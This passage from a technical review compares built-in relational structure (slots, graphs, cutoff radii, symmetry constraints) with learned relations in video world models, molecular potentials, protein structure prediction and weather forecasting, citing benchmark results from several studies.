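So for Push-T, good slots seem to be enough, and part of the apparent failure to learn interactions came from failing to separate the objects. This does not explain the CLEVRER result, because the August study included no counterfactual questions. Push-T also involves just one pusher and one block, which leaves few interactions to learn. Slots were also not essential for coping with changes in the objects' appearance. The slot model held up best, but DINO-WM, which has no slots, lost only a moderate amount of performance.

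In September, *World-As-Graph* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added the explicit relations that Battaglia and colleagues had called for. Its model connects each slot to the few slots most similar to it, passes messages along these connections, and keeps a separate memory for each object. It also chooses which objects to hide by how central they are in the graph. On counterfactual questions, it scored 73.8 per cent with VideoSAUR slots, 5 points ahead of Causal-JEPA, and 75.5 per cent with SAVi slots, 15 points ahead. On Push-T it reached 90.7 per cent.

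Across all CLEVRER questions with VideoSAUR slots, the full model beat Causal-JEPA by 1.97 points, and the graph accounts for only part of this gain. Removing the graph lowered the score by 0.74 points, while removing the part that carries each object's memory into the future lowered it by 1.16. Graphs with randomly chosen connections did worse on every type of question than graphs based on similarity, although similarity is an odd basis for physical connections, since a ball is as likely to hit a cube as another ball.

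An experiment from October suggests why built-in relations may add so little. In *Inside-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) gave a video model a few numbers for every pair of objects, intended to represent relations such as "inside" or "above". They trained the model to predict future states, then measured how well these numbers tracked the real relations, using the AUC, where 0.5 is chance. On real videos of people handling objects, the trained numbers scored 0.536, the same as numbers from an untrained part with random weights. When the model also had to identify the action from the numbers, the score rose to 0.634. A linear probe on all the information about each pair scored at least 0.86 with or without this extra task. The relations were therefore available in the model, but training on prediction alone did not lead it to encode them in the numbers intended for them.

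## Relations in science: supplied or learned

A video model has to find objects before it can relate them. In many scientific problems, the entities are already given, such as the atoms of a molecule, the amino acids of a protein or the points of a weather grid. The designer only has to decide whether to specify which of them interact or have the network learn this.

### Molecules and the cutoff radius

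To simulate a molecule, chemists need its energy for any arrangement of its atoms. They also need the force on each atom, which depends on how the energy changes when that atom moves. Quantum-mechanical calculations supply both but are slow, so researchers train networks to approximate them. Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026), in *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, review these networks, most of which are graph networks that work roughly as follows:

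1. Each atom becomes a node that records its element.
2. An edge connects every pair of atoms closer than a cutoff radius, commonly 6 to 12 ångströms. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 ångströms long.
3. The atoms exchange messages along the edges for several rounds.
4. The network computes an energy for each atom and adds these energies up.

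The cutoff relies on the assumption that distant atoms hardly affect each other. This is often true, and it lets a network trained on small molecules handle a long polymer made of similar pieces. But the assumption fails for electric charges. Suppose two ions are 7 ångströms apart in empty space and the cutoff is 6. No edge connects them, and extra rounds of message passing do not help because there is no atom in between to pass messages on. However much training data it has, the network must predict the same energy at 7 ångströms as at 20, although the true electrostatic energy, proportional to 1/r, is almost three times as large at 7.

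Creed and colleagues describe a study in which local models were accurate for a liquid but failed for its vapour and for small clusters. Interfaces between materials cause similar problems. However, powerful short-range models now succeed on some tests with shifting charges if their effective cutoff is large enough, so the failure depends on the cutoff radius as well as on the use of a graph.

### A transformer with no molecular graph

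Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, removed the graph. They used the architecture of the language model Llama 2 with its attention mechanism unchanged. The input lists each atom's element and coordinates, with extra tokens for the molecule's charge and spin. They removed the position codes because the order of the atoms in the list is arbitrary.

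The network trained on four million examples from OMol25, a collection of quantum-mechanical calculations on biomolecules, metal complexes, electrolytes and other structures. It first learned to predict rounded values one token at a time, as a language model predicts words, and then to output unrounded energies and forces.

After training, attention between two atoms fell with the distance between them, roughly as 1/r² in the early layers and 1/r in the later ones. In the early layers it dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, the range in which designers usually set the cutoff. Kreiman and colleagues note that electrostatic forces also fall as 1/r² and electrostatic energies as 1/r. The resemblance may be loose, because an attention weight is a share of a total rather than a force, and the network can rescale the values that the weight multiplies. Kreiman and colleagues did not edit the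 attention weights to test how the predictions depend on them.

The range of the learned attention varied across atoms and layers. For each atom, the researchers measured the smallest radius that contained 90 per cent of its attention. In early layers this radius was similar for crowded and isolated atoms, but in later layers it was larger for isolated ones. Within some layers it varied from about 2 to 15 ångströms. Some attention heads had patterns that a designer would be unlikely to choose. One attended almost entirely to the nearest atom, and another attended more to distant atoms than to close ones.

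Real molecules have no single known exponent to compare with the attention, so the researchers also created artificial energies. They kept the molecular shapes but defined the energy as the sum of 1/r^α over all pairs of atoms, with α equal to 1, 2 or 4. They then trained networks on each version and fitted an exponent to the attention weights. With small networks and little data, the fitted exponents rose with the true ones but differed substantially from them. With more data and larger networks, the fitted exponents were close to the true values but slightly too low, especially for α = 4. The reported correlation (R² = 0.98) is less informative because there were only three exponents.

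Attention can represent such a law because a dot product can compute a squared distance. If the tokens contain each atom's position **r** and its squared length, suitable queries and keys give the score

−σ(|**r**ᵢ|² + |**r**ⱼ|² − 2**r**ᵢ·**r**ⱼ) = −σr²,

where r is the distance between atoms i and j. The softmax turns this score into a bell curve, proportional to e^(−σr²). Several heads with different values of σ provide bell curves of different widths, and a weighted sum of these can approximate 1/r^α over a limited range of distances.

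Kreiman and colleagues compared their largest transformer with eSEN, a graph network with built-in rotational symmetry. Both learned from the same data with similar amounts of computation. The test molecules had compositions that did not appear in the training data. Energies are in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV).

| | eSEN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training computation | about 10²⁰ operations | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations |
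| Training speed | 32,000 atoms per second | 42,000 atoms per second |
| Time for 100 atoms | 26.3 ms | 17.2 ms |
| Energy error | 129.8 meV | 118.0 meV |
| Force error | 13.0 meV per ångström | 18.4 meV per ångström |

The transformer's energy error was 9 per cent lower, but its force error was 41 per cent higher. Forces matter more for many purposes because simulations use them to move the atoms. In short simulations of ten molecules, the transformer still reproduced the distances between atoms better than eSEN, judged against a larger reference model. Its predicted forces conserved energy only after the researchers trained it further to derive them from the energy, which made training less stable.

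Even without a graph, the network still had the relational structure of any transformer, with a separate token for each atom and the same operation applied to every pair. It also computed an energy for each atom and combined these into the total.

A supplied graph can also harm learning when the task does not depend on it. Suppose a network is trained to count the atoms in a molecule, using data in which every atom has exactly four neighbours. The network can count the messages and divide by four. On a molecule whose atoms have two neighbours each, it will output half the true number. Kreiman and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this kind of overfitting, including one in which graph-based potentials adapted to the training graphs and performed poorly on new molecular geometries. A transformer's graph is always complete, so it cannot overfit to a pattern of missing edges, though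 it can still overfit in other ways.

### From AlphaFold to SimpleFold

Protein prediction has also moved towards less built-in structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, and the task is to predict the positions of its atoms from the sequence of residues. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published in 2021, had three main sources of relational information:

- **Related proteins.** The system lines up the sequence with those of related proteins. Residues that change together during evolution are often in contact.
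- **Pairs and triangles.** It keeps a vector for every pair of residues and revises each one using every third residue. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart. A protein with 256 residues has 65,536 ordered pairs and almost 17 million ordered triples.
- **Geometry.** A final module turns this information into coordinates in a way that respects rotations and shifts of the whole protein.

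AlphaFold 3 (2024) kept the pair vectors and triangle updates but replaced the geometric module with a diffusion model, which starts from random positions and gradually removes the noise. The diffusion model has no built-in rotational symmetry and learns from randomly rotated examples.

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by removing the aligned sequences, the pair vectors, the triangle updates and the geometric module. It uses a standard transformer whose main part has one token per residue. The table compares it with three other models on two sets of proteins. The TM-score measures how well the predicted overall shape matches the true one, and 1 is a perfect match.

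| Model | Evolutionary information | Pair vectors | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Aligned sequences | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| AlphaFlow | Aligned sequences | Yes | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | Protein language model | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | Protein language model | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

On CASP14, the harder set, SimpleFold was far behind AlphaFold 2. Much of the gap may come from AlphaFold 2's use of aligned sequences and its different training objective, and SimpleFold's lack of pair vectors is probably not the main reason. ESMFold has pair vectors but did no better than SimpleFold on that set. Like SimpleFold, it gets its evolutionary information from a language model trained on protein sequences rather than from aligned sequences, as AlphaFold 2 does. AlphaFlow is AlphaFold 2 retrained to generate a range of possible structures,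 as SimpleFold does, and this change alone lowered its score by 0.105 points.

SimpleFold's simpler layers did not always make it faster. For a protein of 256 residues, one pass through SimpleFold takes about 1.4 trillion operations, compared with 31 trillion for AlphaFold 2, but SimpleFold needs hundreds of passes to produce a structure. With the default 500 steps, its largest version took 37 seconds for 256 residues, while AlphaFold 2 took 8 seconds. For 1,024 residues, both took about 111 seconds. Using 200 steps reduced SimpleFold's time for the longer protein to 45 seconds.

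Some of the structure missing from SimpleFold's architecture also entered through its training data. Only about 160,000 of the roughly 9 million protein structures it trained on came from experiments. The others were mostly predictions by AlphaFold and ESMFold, both of which use pair vectors. In a smaller version of SimpleFold, accuracy tended to improve as Wang and colleagues added more of these predictions. The training objective also penalizes errors in the distances between atoms up to 15 ångströms apart. A plain transformer can thus learn much of what the specialized models have learned, but this is weaker evidence that it could have matched them using experimental structures alone.

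### Graphs on a globe

Weather models use graphs partly because the Earth is round. On a quarter-degree latitude-longitude grid, neighbouring points are about 28 kilometres apart on the equator but only about 120 metres apart in the last row before a pole. An ordinary convolution would treat both distances as one step.

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, solves this with a mesh of almost evenly spaced points. It passes information from the grid to the mesh, exchanges messages along the mesh's short and long edges, and passes the results back. The company's 2025 model, WeatherNext 2, also uses a mesh, but the points exchange information through attention. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts combines the two approaches in AIFS, which began operational forecasts in February 2025. Its graph layers move information to and from a coarser grid, where a transformer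 processes it.

Microsoft's Aurora, also from 2025, has no explicit graph, but its transformer still restricts which points can interact directly by limiting attention to local windows. Some restriction is hard to avoid, because full attention over the 1,038,240 points of a quarter-degree grid would have to score about a trillion pairs.

In all these designs, the supplied relations mainly describe where points are on the globe. The networks still have to learn other relations, such as how Pacific sea temperatures affect rainfall in Australia. The models also differ in training data and objectives, so comparing their forecast scores does not isolate the benefit of a graph.

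### Rotational symmetry at scale

When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A designer can build this symmetry into the network, as in eSEN, or train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies.

*Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains that building rotational symmetry into a network restricts the operations its layers can use. For example, many networks replace negative numbers with zero. This turns the arrow (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn anticlockwise then gives (0, 1). If the turn comes first, the arrow becomes (1, 1), which has no negative numbers to replace. The results differ, so the operation breaks the symmetry. A symmetric network can safely apply such operations to quantities that do not change under rotation, such as lengths.

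In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested whether this restriction is still worthwhile with plenty of data and computation. They trained two transformers to predict the motion of colliding solid objects, one ordinary and one with built-in symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts. At every budget between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations, the symmetric transformer's error was about half the ordinary one's. According to their fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

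This advantage may be much smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time. Their symmetric transformer used the hardware less efficiently. It also learned better from small datasets, but the ordinary transformer closed that gap when it was trained on the examples thousands of times with random rotations, reflections and shifts.

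Both transformers had other relations built in. Half of their attention heads could attend only to parts of the same object, and both networks moved each object as a rigid whole. In preliminary tests, enforcing rigidity improved the predictions substantially.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) later found, in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, that the benefit of symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of graph network on up to 34 million molecules. The error fell approximately as C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. The exponent γ was 0.14 for a network without rotational symmetry and 0.40 for the symmetric network eSEN, with two other symmetric networks in between. Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the error by 28 per cent for the network without symmetry and by 60 per cent for eSEN. Training the network without symmetry on rotated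 copies of the molecules did not improve its exponent.

These results do not settle whether a transformer needs built-in symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because larger ones were unstable to train, and their unconstrained graph network got worse with more layers. If their curves continued to 10²⁰ operations, that network's error would be more than 25 times eSEN's. With about that much computation, Kreiman and colleagues' transformer had a force error only 41 per cent higher than eSEN's and a lower energy error. The datasets and error measures differ, but the poor scaling exponent evidently does not apply to every network without rotational symmetry.

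Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, reached a more favourable conclusion about learning symmetry. They scaled up PET, a network that keeps the cutoff graph but applies an ordinary transformer within each neighbourhood. With large datasets, networks without built-in symmetry could be faster and more accurate than those with it, though they often needed more passes through the data.

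To explain why designers can drop some symmetries and not others, Bigi and colleagues estimated how many transformed copies of a structure would cover each symmetry in steps of about 0.1 ångströms:

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror inversion | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift, in a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Order of 30 neighbours | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

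Networks can learn rotations partly because large datasets already contain similar groups of atoms in different orientations. The figure for reordering, like the earlier count for ten planets, is a worst case. Kreiman and colleagues gave the atoms an arbitrary order by adding position codes to their transformer. Shuffling the atoms then changed the predicted energy by less than 5 meV on average, so the network had learned to mostly ignore their order. Still, building in order-independence has almost no downside, and nearly all current potentials include it.

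### When supplied relations pay

A supplied relation helps most when it holds for every input the network will receive. A distance cutoff is safer for a uniform liquid than for separated ions, and a graph of chemical bonds may cause errors when a reaction breaks those bonds.

The number of entities also affects whether relations need to be supplied. With 100,000 atoms, attention would compare 10 billion ordered pairs, while a graph network needs only 5 million edges if each atom has about 50 neighbours within the cutoff. A large simulation can therefore require a graph in practice, even if a transformer could learn the interactions without one.

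Built-in relations also help more when training examples are hard to produce. Creed and colleagues note that producing the quantum-mechanical data usually takes more resources than any other part of developing a potential, and that built-in symmetry helps most with small datasets. But they add that this advantage often disappears in comparisons that account for the extra weights symmetry brings. Choosing better examples can also reduce the amount of data needed. In one study they describe, models trained on 400,000 carefully selected structures matched or outperformed models trained on a collection 250 times as large.

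Enforcing even a correct symmetry can be wasteful if the data make it unnecessary. In *GraViti*, Bresson, Divriotis and colleagues (2026) trained a network to compress a molecule into one vector and reconstruct it. Earlier methods first had to match the reconstructed atoms to the originals, because the order of the atoms is arbitrary. Chemical databases, however, list atoms in a consistent order, so they compared the two lists directly. They kept the order-independent encoder and dropped only the matching step. Their network perfectly reconstructed 98.4 per cent of molecules with up to 32 heavy atoms, compared with 73.3 per cent for the best matching-based method. On graphs with no natural order, direct comparison almost always failed.

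A designer can also supply some relations and leave the rest to be learned. Creed and colleagues describe a recent potential that combines attention within each atom's neighbourhood with attention between all atoms. The local part uses the known importance of nearby atoms, and the global part can learn interactions that a cutoff would exclude. This approach has worked with about 100 million training examples.
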